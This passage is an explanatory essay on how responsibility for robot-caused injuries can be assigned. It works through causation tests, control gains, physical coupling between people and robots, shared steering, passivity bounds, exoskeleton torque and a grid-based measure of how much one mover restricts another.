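# Responsibility for embodied robots: physical coupling, real-time constraints and interaction dynamics

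## What it means to be responsible for what a robot does

Embodied robots, such as factory arms, humanoids, exoskeletons and automated vehicles, sense the physical world and act on it with their own bodies. When one contributes to an injury, somebody must determine who is responsible. Any machine with a maker, an owner and a user raises that question, but robots complicate it because the harmful movement can result from the combined actions of the robot and a person, sometimes within a fraction of a second.

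In an invented case, a worker and a robot arm are carrying a long panel across a workshop, one at each end. The controller keeps the arm's end of the panel on a planned path. A trolley is in the way, so the worker steps left and pulls the panel with him. The arm pushes back towards its path. The panel swings, and one corner breaks the wrist of a woman walking past.

Asking who is responsible for what a robot did can mean asking who caused it, whose job it was to prevent it, who pays for it, or who is to blame, and the answers may be different parties. The worker's pull and the arm's push both helped cause the swing. It may have been the worker's job to check the route and the factory's job to keep people out of the area. The factory's insurer may pay. Possibly nobody deserves blame, or the blame may belong to an engineer who chose a setting six months earlier and wasn't there that day.

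### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has a different sense in each of those questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. An actor need not be the only cause or the main one. Events and conditions can also be causally responsible, so the trolley is causally responsible, as are the people involved.

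Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. It exists before any accident and whether or not one happens. If the worker is instructed to watch the far corner, he has that responsibility even on days when nothing goes wrong.

Liability means being subject to legal sanction or owing compensation for an outcome. A criminal conviction generally requires both an act and a mental element such as intention or recklessness. In common-law countries, claims for compensation are often based on negligence, which requires that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A party can also be liable without being at fault. For example, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong, and a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product.

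Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility, which means being open to praise or blame, into attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to people when it was an exercise of their own agency, so that it makes sense to ask for their reasons. People are accountable for it when they also fell short of a duty or of the care that others could expect, and so deserve resentment or a demand for an apology. For example, the worker could explain why he stepped left without owing anyone an apology.

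Hart also described capacity-responsibility, the understanding, reasoning and self-control that a person needs to answer for anything. Porter and colleagues assume people have it and leave it off their list. They exclude robots from most of their scheme, arguing that an AI system can be a cause and have tasks but cannot owe duties, be liable or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

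Being a cause is necessary for liability and for moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either. People often confuse these senses of responsibility. NHS England has advised its patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it so strongly with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated once the distinction is clear. The panel case supports their view, because one can say that the worker's step caused the swing without saying whether he did anything wrong.

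Who is responsible also depends on which event is in question. The swing, the broken wrist and the decision to run a walkway past the bench are separate events, and a factory manager might be to blame for the walkway without having had any part in the swing.

### What counts as a cause

People usually test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without it, which lawyers call the "but for" test. The test fails when two causes were each enough on their own. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, the test implies that neither fire caused the loss, because the other would still have destroyed the house. Wright and Puppe point out in *Causation* (2016) that this result contradicts both common sense and court decisions.

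They defend a different test, known as NESS, which stands for Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. According to Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Hart and Tony Honoré first described it and the legal scholar Richard Wright worked it out in detail. Under this test, a condition was a cause if it belonged to a group of conditions that actually held and were together enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of the group would not have been enough without it. Wright calls this weak necessity, as *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains. The condition has to be necessary only within one sufficient group, even if another group would have produced the same result.

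Suppose first that the panel swung far enough to hit the passer-by only because the worker pulled and the arm pushed. One set of conditions sufficient for the collision contains the pull, the push, the length of the panel and the position of the passer-by. If either force were removed, the corner would miss her, so both are causes. The "but for" test gives the same answer.

Now suppose that either force alone would have been enough to cause the outcome. The "but for" test then counts neither partner as a cause. Under NESS, the arm's push, the panel's length and the passer-by's position form a sufficient set that does not include the worker's pull, and the push is necessary to that set. The same reasoning applies to the worker's pull, so both partners are again causes.

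Causes are harder to identify when the forces are unequal. Halpern discusses an example of Wright's in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. The same numbers can describe force, with the arm pushing with 15 units, the worker pulling with 13, and 14 being enough to swing the panel. The arm's push is clearly a cause. On Halpern's analysis, whether the worker's pull is also a cause depends on what else the arm could have done. If the arm can only push at full strength or not at all, the pull makes no difference, because the arm's 15 units are enough without it and the worker's 13 are too few alone. If the arm can push with any strength from 0 to 15, as an arm that adjusts its force continuously can, the pull is a cause, because with the arm at 4 units the panel swings only if the worker pulls as well.

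The test can also count the actions of people who were nowhere near the workshop as causes. Causation runs along chains in which each link passes the test, so an engineer's setting can be a cause of the arm's push and, through it, of the injury. The list of causes soon becomes long. Wright and Puppe narrow it for legal purposes by requiring that the wrongful aspect of someone's conduct, rather than the conduct as a whole, caused the injury. A worker who skipped that morning's glove inspection did something wrong, but the missing inspection had nothing to do with the arm's swing.

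Halpern objects to NESS because nobody has defined "sufficient". In his example, again taken from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning and drinking look sufficient for a death, so the poison seems to pass the test even though the bullet killed her. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern doubts that this helps without a formal model that specifies the variables and how they affect each other. The objection matters in practice for robot accidents because whether a given push was "enough" depends on the panel's mass, the grip and the timing. Two competent engineers with different models of the carry may disagree about who was a cause.

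A second difficulty is that Halpern restricts his formal models to cases without feedback, where one variable may affect another but never the reverse. When a worker and a robot arm hold a panel together, the worker pulls harder because the arm resists, and the arm resists because the worker pulls. Halpern notes that choosing different variables can often remove such circles. One way is to divide the carry into short time steps, so that each push depends only on earlier ones. Both partners are then causes at step after step, which is true but does little to settle who is responsible.

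One possible measure of how much each partner contributed is the degree of causal responsibility, which Halpern and Hana Chockler define as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate cause alone. If both forces were needed, N is 0 and each partner scores 1. If either would have sufficed, N is 1 and each scores 1/2. The scores add up to 2 in the first case, so a court could not use them as percentages of the damages, and Halpern himself calls the definition naive.

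### Control, knowledge and blame

Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome, and Porter and colleagues set two further conditions. The control condition is that the person could practically have chosen not to be a cause of the outcome. The knowledge condition is that the person was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where it seems someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for doing so.

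The worker had a stop button, so in principle he could have halted the arm. But if the corner reached the passer-by before the worker could have let go of the panel and pressed the button, he had no practical choice once the swing began. His earlier choice to step left was free, but he may not have met the knowledge condition. If nobody had told him that the arm pushes back when it leaves its path, he could hardly have foreseen the swing, whereas the engineer who selected that behaviour could have.

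Halpern gives the knowledge condition a mathematical form. The degree of blame for an act is the degree of causal responsibility that its author should expect it to have, averaged over the situations the author considers possible:

blame = Σ p(s) × r(s)

Here p(s) is the probability the person assigns to situation s before acting, and r(s) is the act's degree of responsibility for the harm in that situation. Suppose a supervisor raises the arm's speed, and the extra speed turns a near miss into an injury whenever someone is walking past. If the supervisor believes someone walks past during one carry in 50, the degree of blame is 0.02. If the shift plan on the office wall shows people passing during half of all carries, and the supervisor ought to have read it, the degree of blame relative to that better-informed state of mind is 0.5, although the act and the injury are the same. The formula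 does not determine which state of mind to use. Halpern's example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure, and he expects the lawyers in such a case to argue about what the doctor should have known.

### The control loop and the people around it

To see who could have known or controlled what, one needs a rough picture of how the arm moves. A robot regulates its motion through a repeating cycle called a control loop. Sensors measure where the arm is, a computer compares this with where it should be, and the motors act on the difference.

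In its simplest form, the computing step is one multiplication, u = K × e, where e is the gap between the intended and measured positions, u is the force the controller orders, and K is a number called the gain. The arm then behaves as if a spring tied it to its path. If the worker pulls the panel 3 centimetres off course, a gain of 200 newtons per metre makes the arm push back with 6 newtons, roughly the weight of a 600-gram bag. A gain of 2,000 makes it push back with 60. The higher gain positions the panel more accurately when the path is clear, but produces dangerous forces when the arm meets an obstacle. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, therefore describes gains as a "physical interaction policy". Whoever picks K decides how hard the robot will later push against people in its way.

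Real robots run several such loops, one inside another. In the monograph's account, the controllers for motor currents and joints react within microseconds to milliseconds. Planners, which choose the route to the bench or a way round a trolley, work over seconds or minutes. Learning from recorded data may continue for as long as the robot is in use. The slower layers set targets for the faster ones, which send information back.

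In fast control loops, lateness is itself a fault. The monograph gives a hypothetical example of a controller that should update every 10 milliseconds but stalls for 100. If the corner of the panel is moving at one metre per second, it travels 1 centimetre between normal updates and 10 centimetres during the stall, while the arm keeps executing an old command.

People enter these loops at different points and at very different times.

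| Party | Where the party enters the loop | In the panel case |
|---|---|---|
| Designer, who makes the arm, its controller or its learned model | Before sale: sensors, motor limits, the control rule | Chose a rule that pushes the arm back to its path |
| Integrator, who fits the robot into a workplace | At installation: gains, speed limits, gripper, stopping behaviour | Set a high gain and tested it with a shorter panel |
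| Deployer, the organisation that puts the robot to use | Around the loop: layout, staffing, training, pace of work | Ran a walkway past the bench |
| Operator, who runs or monitors the robot | During use: goals, pushes and pulls, the stop button | Stepped left to avoid the trolley |
| Maintenance provider | Between uses: repairs and software updates | Installed an update the night before |
| Bystander, who has no role in running the robot | Only as something the sensors detect or miss | Walked within reach of the corner |

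*Physical AI* assigns duties to most of these positions. Model developers should document what their models can and cannot do, hardware manufacturers should address mechanical and electrical hazards, integrators should validate operating limits, and maintenance providers should track changes that affect safety. "Operators" should maintain safeguards and procedures for intervening, a duty that in a factory falls partly on the firm and partly on the person beside the robot arm. The monograph adds that these engineering duties do not by themselves determine legal liability.

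The worker affects the fastest control loop physically, since every change in his grip alters the force that the arm's sensors measure. However, he cannot follow or correct a calculation that repeats every few milliseconds. The people who shaped that calculation had weeks to think about it but were absent when the panel swung.

### The claim that robots spread responsibility further

Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category* (*Frontiers in Robotics and AI*), generalizes this kind of observation. AI systems without a body often distribute responsibility through institutions and data pipelines. When a bank's scoring program wrongly refuses a loan, for instance, responsibility is spread across the bank, the software supplier and whoever collected the data. Küçükuncular argues that robots also distribute responsibility through "physical coupling, real time constraints,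 and interaction dynamics that can make oversight fragile". Oversight here means monitoring a system and being able to correct or stop it.

The words "additionally" and "can" limit the claim. "Additionally" means that a robot has all the institutional complications of software, plus others. "Can" means that oversight of a robot is not always fragile, and the sentence does not imply that robots are harder to oversee than software in every case.

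Küçükuncular warns that treating the two kinds of system as equivalent leads to two errors. The first is attributing too much responsibility to the machine, as when an accident report on the panel ends with "robot malfunction". The second is failing to specify what people and organisations need to deploy the machine accountably, as when a manual makes the worker "responsible for safe operation" without mentioning training or how much time he would have to react. Fair role assignments and meaningful human control are attempts to supply what such a manual omits. Meaningful human control requires that a system respond to human reasons and that someone who understands it can answer for it.

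The article is short, and the journal labels it an opinion piece. It has 25 references and no data, equations or worked cases. It discusses collisions, unwanted touch and whether a human override is possible in practice or only in name. But it mentions the three mechanisms together in a single sentence, and does not define them or explain how they move responsibility from one party to another. *What ethical AI and robots could mean* (Sedlakova, 2026), a related opinion piece in the same journal, cites the article for the distinction between AI and robots. Sedlakova similarly warns against crediting AI with too much responsibility and people with too little, but concentrates on AI systems and does not develop the mechanisms either.

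The article's central claim also doesn't specify whether robots distribute causal or moral responsibility, although the article criticizes researchers for shifting between causal and moral agency. Causal responsibility spreads when more parties help produce the harm, and moral responsibility spreads when more parties have enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. A robot could easily increase the number of parties who contribute to a harm while reducing the number who deserve blame. The mechanisms that spread each kind of responsibility therefore need separate definitions and evidence.

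Physical coupling is a two-way exchange of force and motion between a person and a robot, either directly or through an object they both hold or steer, as when the worker and the arm push on each other through the panel. A real-time constraint is a deadline set by physical motion, after which a correct action no longer prevents the outcome. For example, pressing the stop button too late does not prevent a broken wrist. Interaction dynamics are the ways each party's behaviour changes what the other can do or tends to do, within seconds or over months. For example, the worker has to step left when the arm blocks half the aisle, and after a month of smooth carries he no longer looks at the far corner.

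## Physical coupling: a person and a robot moving the same object

The panel couples the worker and the arm even though they never touch. *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (Losey, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) extends this idea to remote control with force feedback, where motors in the operator's handle convey the forces acting on a distant robot. The survey also covers exoskeletons and jointly carried objects, such as a bulky table.

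One practical test for coupling is whether the robot's motion would change straight away if the person gripped harder or let go, and whether the person's hand would move if the robot pushed harder or went slack. With the panel, both would happen. A worker may read on a warehouse robot's screen which shelf to visit, but he can stay where he is, so the two exchange information without being coupled. The woman walking past the bench was near the arm but not coupled to it until the corner struck her wrist.

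A person and a robot can share control of one motion without being physically coupled. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, asked 24 people to guide a robot arm in the next room along a path shown on a screen. Software combined two commands, u = γ × u_r + (1 − γ) × u_h, where u_h is the position the person commanded, u_r is the position from the robot's own controller, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.8, the controller supplied four fifths of the command. The participants' handle gave no force feedback, so they could not feel the controller's share, and gripping harder did not change γ. When a person and a robot are physically coupled, the person can use their muscles and the robot its motors to change the weights during the movement.

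### Two springs on one handle

The simplest model of coupling is a handle that slides along a rail, with a person and a robot both holding it. Each pulls the handle towards a target like a spring, as the arm did with its path. The person's target is x_h and the person's stiffness, in newtons per metre, is k_h. The robot's are x_r and k_r. With the handle at position x, the person pulls with a force of k_h(x_h − x) and the robot with k_r(x_r − x). The handle comes to rest where the two forces add up to zero:

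x = (k_h·x_h + k_r·x_r) / (k_h + k_r)

The result is an average of the two targets, weighted by stiffness. The robot's target has weight k_r/(k_h + k_r), which corresponds to γ in Pan and colleagues' formula.

Suppose the person is trying to hold the handle at 0 with a stiffness of 200 N/m, and the robot's target is 10 centimetres away with a stiffness of 600 N/m. The handle rests at 7.5 centimetres, three quarters of the way to the robot's target. It is 7.5 centimetres from the person's target, so the person pulls with 200 × 0.075 = 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. It is 2.5 centimetres from the robot's target, so the robot pulls the other way with 600 × 0.025 = 15 newtons.

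Those forces are equal because the handle is at rest, and they would be equal whichever partner dominated. When the handle speeds up or slows down, they differ only by the force needed to accelerate it, which is small for a light handle. An investigator who finds 15 newtons on each side in the robot's log therefore cannot tell from the forces which partner dominated.

Adding the position does not settle the matter either, as the last row below shows.

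| Situation | Person's stiffness and target | Robot's stiffness and target | Handle rests at | Force on each side | Person's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person holds loosely | 200 N/m, 0 cm | 600 N/m, 10 cm | 7.5 cm | 15 N | 25% |
| Person stiffens | 600 N/m, 0 cm | 600 N/m, 10 cm | 5 cm | 30 N | 50% |
| Different partners, same readings | 600 N/m, 5 cm | 200 N/m, 15 cm | 7.5 cm | 15 N | 75% |

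The first and last rows have identical readings, although the robot dominates in one and the person in the other. A record of the movement leading up to the rest position would help by showing who was pushing with the motion and who was resisting it. To work out the weights, though, the investigator needs the stiffness and target of both the robot and the person. The robot's controller uses its own values and can log them, but the person's are unknown.

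In the second row, the person has tensed up, raising their stiffness to 600 N/m, and the handle moves back to 5 centimetres. This shifts some control of the handle from the robot to the person without a button, a spoken command or any change in the robot's program. The force on each side has doubled, so the log shows both partners pulling harder when control is divided more evenly.

A steady opposing force also does not prove that the partners disagreed. Reed and Peshkin (2008), in *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams*, observed that two people moving an object together kept pulling against each other when the object was at rest. They tentatively compare this to the way a person tenses opposing muscles to stiffen an arm against disturbances. However, the pairs had no effective joint strategy against brief disturbances, and a trolley in the aisle is roughly that kind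 of disturbance.

### Sharing a steering wheel

In a car with haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both turn one motorised steering wheel, and each can sense the other's effort through it. *Kinesthetic Interaction* (Reed, Peshkin and colleagues, 2005) describes a wheel built by Griffiths and Gillespie that pushed slightly in the direction its controller had computed. The wheel reduced the visual demands of driving.

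*Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi, 2020) models such a wheel with an equation of the same form as the two-spring formula. Angles replace distances, impedance replaces stiffness, and the road adds a third torque through the steering linkage. Impedance is how strongly a body resists being moved off its course, and it includes damping, a resistance that grows with speed. Drivers change their impedance when they tighten their grip, put a second hand on the wheel, shift posture or tense opposing muscles. The automation changes its own by adjusting its controller's gains, which its designers keep modest so that the driver can always turn the wheel against the motor.

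Engineers call this negotiation, though neither side has to decide anything. In the model, a driver who tenses up in fright gains authority over the wheel even if he has not worked out where to steer. A driver can also take over unannounced through the pedals, as in the Tesla crash in which the driver's foot overrode Autopilot.

Negotiation can also produce a motion that neither side intended. Izadi and colleagues simulated a driver and an automation system whose intended steering angles had opposite signs. When the automation's impedance was fixed, the two commands cancelled and the wheel stayed almost straight. If the driver were steering left around an obstacle and the automation were steering right, the car would hit the obstacle, even though either one alone would have avoided it.

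The proposed remedy is to let the automation vary its impedance. Izadi and colleagues' controller repeatedly chooses the impedance values that minimise the disagreement between the two torques while still supplying the minimum torque needed for a safe manoeuvre. When the simulated driver and the automation agreed, the automation roughly matched the driver's impedance. When they disagreed, it became less stiff and gave way. Specifying a larger minimum torque made the driver and the automation pull harder against each other.

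Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, simulated a driver and an automation system that had both detected an obstacle. In what they call autopilot mode, the automation lowers its gains, which gives the driver more control. In active safety mode, it raises them and so takes over when the driver's steering is too weak to clear the obstacle. The controller weighs three quantities: the gap between the wheel's angle and the driver's intended angle, the gap between the wheel's angle and the automation's intended angle, and the torque between driver and automation. Someone has to choose the weights, and giving more weight to the first gap favours the driver's intention, even if it is mistaken, while giving more to the second favours the automation's.

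Both studies are simulations in which the controller is given the driver's intended angle and impedance, information a real car does not have. Izadi and colleagues point out that force sensors cannot reveal what a person intends while both sides are pushing, which is the problem the investigator had with the handle. They plan to estimate the driver's stiffness from grip force. In their first experiments, they plan to learn the driver's intention by telling participants which path to follow, but after a crash on a public road, nobody can be sure which path the driver intended.

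### Stable alone, unstable together

Two partners can also cause harm by both correcting the same error. Suppose a car is 10 centimetres to the right of the middle of its lane, and the driver always overcorrects by a fifth. Alone, the driver moves the car 12 centimetres left, which leaves it 2 centimetres to the left of the middle. The next correction leaves it 0.4 centimetres to the right, and soon the error is too small to notice. A lane-keeping system that overcorrected by the same fraction would do equally well on its own.

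If both correct a 10-centimetre error at the same moment, before either can respond to the other's correction, they move the car 24 centimetres and leave it 14 centimetres to the left. The next pair of corrections leaves it 19.6 centimetres to the right, and the one after that 27.4 to the left. Each pair multiplies the error by 1 − g, where g is the total correction as a fraction of the error, so the error shrinks only if g is between 0 and 2. The driver and the lane-keeping system each have g = 1.2, so an engineer who tested them separately would find nothing wrong with either, but together they have g = 2.4 and the error grows.

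Machines that people hold can start to shake for a related reason, and engineers have an exact condition for when this can happen. A computer imitates a spring by measuring the handle's position at regular intervals and holding the motor's force constant in between, so the force is half an interval late on average. As a hand pushes the handle in, the motor resists a little less than a real spring would, and as the handle comes back, it pushes a little more. Over a full cycle the hand gets back more energy than it put in, as if the spring had a small amount of negative friction. Unless real friction in the mechanism absorbs the extra energy, the vibration can grow.

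Colgate and Schenkel (1994), in *Passivity of a class of sampled-data systems*, worked out how much friction is enough. For a simulated spring and damper, the condition is

b > KT/2 + |B|

where b is the physical damping of the device, K the stiffness of the simulated spring, T the interval between measurements and B the damping that the computer simulates. If K is 600 N/m, B is zero and the computer updates every millisecond, b must exceed 0.3 newton-seconds per metre. If it updates every 10 milliseconds, b must exceed 3. A device with a damping of 1 meets the condition at the first rate and fails it at the second. Adding damping in software makes the condition harder to meet, because the simulated damping is late as well.

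A device that meets the condition is passive, meaning that it never gives out more energy than it has taken in. Roberts, Moore and Colgate (2024), in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, supplied a step that the 1994 proof had not properly justified. The general form of the condition, which they confirmed, is

b > (T/2) × Re[(1 − e^(−jωT)) × H(e^(jωT))] / (1 − cos ωT)

and it must hold at every frequency ω up to half the sampling rate. H describes the computer's response, Re takes the real part and j is the square root of −1. For a pure spring, H equals K, the cosine terms cancel, and KT/2 remains. A simulated damper contributes −B cos ωT, which is never larger than |B|.

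The condition covers every user whose hand is passive, whatever its mass, stiffness or grip. If a device fails it, some passive hand will make the combined system unstable, even if everyone who tried the prototype found it steady. A manufacturer can check the condition before selling the device, so it cannot easily blame the shaking on one customer's unusual grip. People are not always passive, since they can push in time with a vibration and add energy to it. Roberts and colleagues show that a small change to the condition allows for users who add a limited amount of energy. Their model leaves out sensor noise, amplifier behaviour and nonlinear effects, and describes movement along a single axis, so meeting the condition does not guarantee that a real arm will be steady.

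### How much control people feel

An investigator who cannot tell from the log what the person intended might ask them. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects. They measure it with questionnaires and, indirectly, through intentional binding, the tendency to judge the delay between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was.

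Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, tested both measures on 46 students in 23 pairs. A screen separated the partners, and each held a small motorised arm that moved a cursor towards one of two virtual buttons. In the joint trials, the cursor was midway between the partners' hand positions and a simulated spring pulled each hand towards it, so the set-up resembled the two-spring model with equal stiffness. Pressing a button produced a tone 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later, and participants estimated the delay. Each student completed 60 trials alone, 60 with a computer partner and 60 with the other student.

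At the end, participants rated whether they had felt they were pressing the button intentionally, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average ratings were 2.57 for working alone, −2.24 for the computer partner and 0.24 for the human partner. Most people's ratings for the human partner were clearly positive or clearly negative, rather than close to the average. In 17 of 22 pairs, one partner started the movements more often than chance would explain. The partner who led usually reported more control.

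The low ratings with the computer were largely accurate. The cursor was at the midpoint of the person's and the computer's positions, so the two had equal weight. But the program recalculated its own position every 2 milliseconds to keep the cursor heading straight for a button it had picked at random. If the student's hand lagged 10 centimetres behind the planned point, the program could set its own position 10 centimetres ahead, which put the midpoint back on course. Students kept only a little influence over the exact path. Equal weights in a formula are therefore poor evidence of equal control when one partner can keep adjusting its own position to cancel out the other's movements.

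Intentional binding was less informative. Woolford and Suzuki expected it to be strongest when people acted alone and weakest with the computer, but found no overall difference between the three conditions (p = 0.30). Within human pairs, students who reported more control showed stronger binding, a fairly large difference of 0.82 standard deviations. An earlier experiment with linked handles, which Woolford and Suzuki discuss, secretly replaced some people's partners with a robot. Binding was stronger with a human partner, yet participants rated their own contribution higher with the robot. Earlier work often used a comparison condition in which people do nothing, and Woolford and Suzuki suspect that this mixes up the effect of moving with the effect of being in control. The two experiments also used very different machine partners, and a program that drags the hand to a button will leave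 people feeling less in control than one that follows along.

People may also behave differently with a robot without realising it. In *Replicating Human-Human Physical Interaction*, Reed, Patton and Peshkin (2007) programmed a robot to take one of the specialised roles that pairs of people tend to develop when moving an object together. Participants believed their partner was human but did not take the matching role. If the robot's designers had relied on the person to do the other half of the job, that half would not have been done, and the person could not have reported the omission.

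Success also affects the feeling of control. In *The sense of agency during skill learning in individuals and dyads*, people learned a haptic coordination task alone or in pairs, and their sense of agency rose as their performance improved. Some of the studies reviewed in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* found that people felt more in control when a robot helped them do better, even when they knew about the help. Other researchers have found that this may not happen when people already feel firmly in control without assistance. *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out more generally that people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel it when they are a central cause. A worker's statement after an accident is therefore weak evidence of how much of the movement was his, though it is still useful, especially for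 establishing what he was trying to do.

### Whether individual responsibility survives

Küçükuncular claims that responsibility is distributed among several parties, which leaves each of them with some. The findings above might suggest the stronger conclusion that coupling dissolves individual responsibility, because the pair makes one movement, the forces are equal, neither partner alone accounts for the instability, and even the person may be wrong about who was leading. The two-spring model shows how much of the responsibility can still be separated.

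Suppose the handle hurts someone if it moves past 6 centimetres. With a stiffness of 200 N/m for the person and 600 N/m for the robot, it reaches 7.5 centimetres. Without the robot it would stay at 0, and without the person it would go to 10. The sensors record 15 newtons from each, but the robot's pull is needed for the injury, while the person's pull holds the handle back.

By the same arithmetic, the handle would have stayed short of 6 centimetres if the robot's stiffness had been below 300 N/m, or if the person's had been above 400 N/m, twice its actual value. The integrator could have limited the robot's stiffness in advance, without time pressure, whereas the person would have had to notice the danger and tense up while the handle was moving.

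Designers who let the automation adjust its own impedance still choose the range it can adjust within, even if nobody chose the value it had at the time of an accident. The constraints in Izadi and Ghasemi's controller stop the automation's stiffness and damping from falling below zero but set no upper limit. Leaving out an upper limit is also a design decision, because a designer can add one.

Counterfactual tests work less well when the harm comes from the opposition itself. The force between the partners is

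F = (k_h × k_r) / (k_h + k_r) × (x_r − x_h)

which stays the same if the two stiffnesses change places. Suppose both are at 600 N/m, with targets 10 centimetres apart, and the handle is a part that breaks at 25 newtons. The force is 30 newtons and it breaks. If either partner had been half as stiff, the force would have been 20 and the part would have survived. The "but for" test names both as causes, the NESS test agrees, and Halpern and Chockler's measure gives each a full score of 1. The two steering commands that cancel in front of an obstacle come out the same way.

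Control and knowledge may still provide a basis for dividing responsibility in these cases, though causation no longer can. The integrator knew, or could have looked up, how much force the part would bear, and could have capped the motor accordingly. The worker could not see the robot's stiffness and had no reason to think that holding firmly was dangerous. If he had been trained to let go whenever the arm resisted, but had gripped harder to save time, he would bear more of the blame, though that would also depend on whether he had enough time to act on his training.

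This reasoning depends on records that somebody must decide to keep. Besides force and position, a useful log for a coupled robot would contain the stiffness, damping and target its controller was using at each moment, and the version of any rule that changed them. A sensor in the handle could also record grip force, which roughly indicates the person's stiffness. Without such records, an investigator may have no way to find the answers to the counterfactual questions.

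### When the robot is worn

An exoskeleton is harder to analyse than a shared handle because the person's limb and the machine's frame move as one. There may be no sensor between them to measure the wearer's effort separately. Losey and colleagues describe a wrist exoskeleton that estimates the force between wearer and device from its position and a model of its own mechanics. They also describe an elbow exoskeleton that estimates torque from the electrical activity of the wearer's muscles. Electrodes on the skin mainly detect activity in muscles near the surface. Some leg exoskeletons infer only which of a few states the wearer intends, such as sitting, standing or walking.

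In a hypothetical example, an elbow exoskeleton adds 1.5 newton-metres of torque for every newton-metre it estimates the wearer is producing. The wearer, who is recovering from an operation, produces 4 newton-metres, but the device estimates 6 and adds 9. The elbow receives 13 newton-metres, which tears a tendon that can withstand only 12.

If the wearer had not contracted the muscle, there would have been no torque, even from the device, because the device amplifies what the wearer does. That makes the wearer a cause of the entire injury, which is true but unhelpful. Without the device, the torque would have been 4 newton-metres and the tendon would have held, but that comparison would count any exoskeleton as a cause, however well it worked. The more revealing comparison keeps both the contraction and the device but corrects the estimate. The device would then have added 6 newton-metres,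 for a total of 10, and the tendon would have held. Wright and Puppe's requirement that the wrongful aspect of someone's conduct caused the injury leads to the same comparison, provided that somebody was at fault for the bad estimate.

To make it, however, the investigator has to know that the wearer produced 4. The log contains only the device's estimate of the wearer's contribution, which was 6. If that estimate had been right, the total would have been 15, and the fault might lie with the clinician who set the assistance at 1.5 for a weak tendon. The log entries, 6 estimated and 9 added, are consistent with either a sensing error by the manufacturer or a poor setting by the clinic.

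Losey and colleagues note that a designer who measures one signal, such as muscle activity or the hand's acceleration, can in theory reconstruct the others with a suitable model. An investigator could similarly calculate the total torque from the forearm's acceleration and weight, then subtract the motor's 9 newton-metres to find the wearer's share. The accuracy of the result would depend on the model of that particular arm, including how the injury had changed the way the wearer used it.

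The patient may not be able to correct the model. If the assistance had been making lifts easier for weeks, he may have come to feel its torque as part of his own strength, and could sincerely say that he lifted the cup himself.

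## Shared space: how one mover limits what another can do

The swinging panel had already blocked part of the walkway before its corner hit the wrist of the woman walking past the bench. If she had seen it coming, she would have had to stop or step aside. A delivery robot that turns across a pedestrian's path also limits her movement without touching her. She slows herself down, but she does so because the robot has removed some of her options.

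When one mover, human or robot, limits another without touching it, a force sensor records nothing. Researchers at Delft University of Technology instead measure how many options one mover takes away from the other. They call this measure Feasible Action-Space Reduction (FeAR) and have published versions for movement on a grid, continuous motion and groups.

### Counting the moves that remain

*Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) models movers on a grid of square cells. In each time step, all movers act at once, and each can stay put or travel one to four cells up, down, left or right, which makes 17 possible moves. A move is feasible if it does not lead to a collision with a wall or another mover.

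To judge a robot's effect on a pedestrian, George and colleagues compare the robot's actual move with the one that others could expect of it in that situation, which they call its *move de rigueur*. Causal tests often ask what would have happened if someone had not acted, but in a shared space even standing still is an action, since a robot that stands in a doorway blocks it. The method assumes that all movers know their expected moves, and that no collision would occur if everyone made them.

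The robot's score towards the pedestrian is

FeAR = (n_expected − n_actual) / n_expected

where n_actual is the number of feasible moves the pedestrian has, given what the robot did, and n_expected is the number she would have had if the robot had made its expected move. Any other movers do what they actually did in both counts.

Suppose the pedestrian has room to go up to four cells forward, two to either side and one back. If the robot waits, as expected, she has 10 feasible moves, counting standing still. Instead, the robot drives into the cell directly in front of her. All four forward moves would hit it, so she has 6 left, and the robot scores (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4.

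A score of 1 means that the robot left her no feasible move, and 0 means that it left her as many as its expected move would have, so a robot that makes its expected move always scores 0. If it leaves her more moves than expected, the score is negative. The fraction can fall below −1, for example if she has 6 moves where the expected behaviour would have left her 2, so George and colleagues set any lower score to −1. They call a mover with a positive score "assertive" and one with a negative score "courteous", based on how it affects someone else's options, whatever it intended.

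The same manoeuvre scores higher in a tight space. If walls beside and behind the pedestrian mean she can only stand still or make one of the four forward moves, the robot cuts her options from 5 to 1 and the manoeuvre scores 0.8. That seems right, since she has lost nearly all the freedom she had.

### From cells to continuous motion

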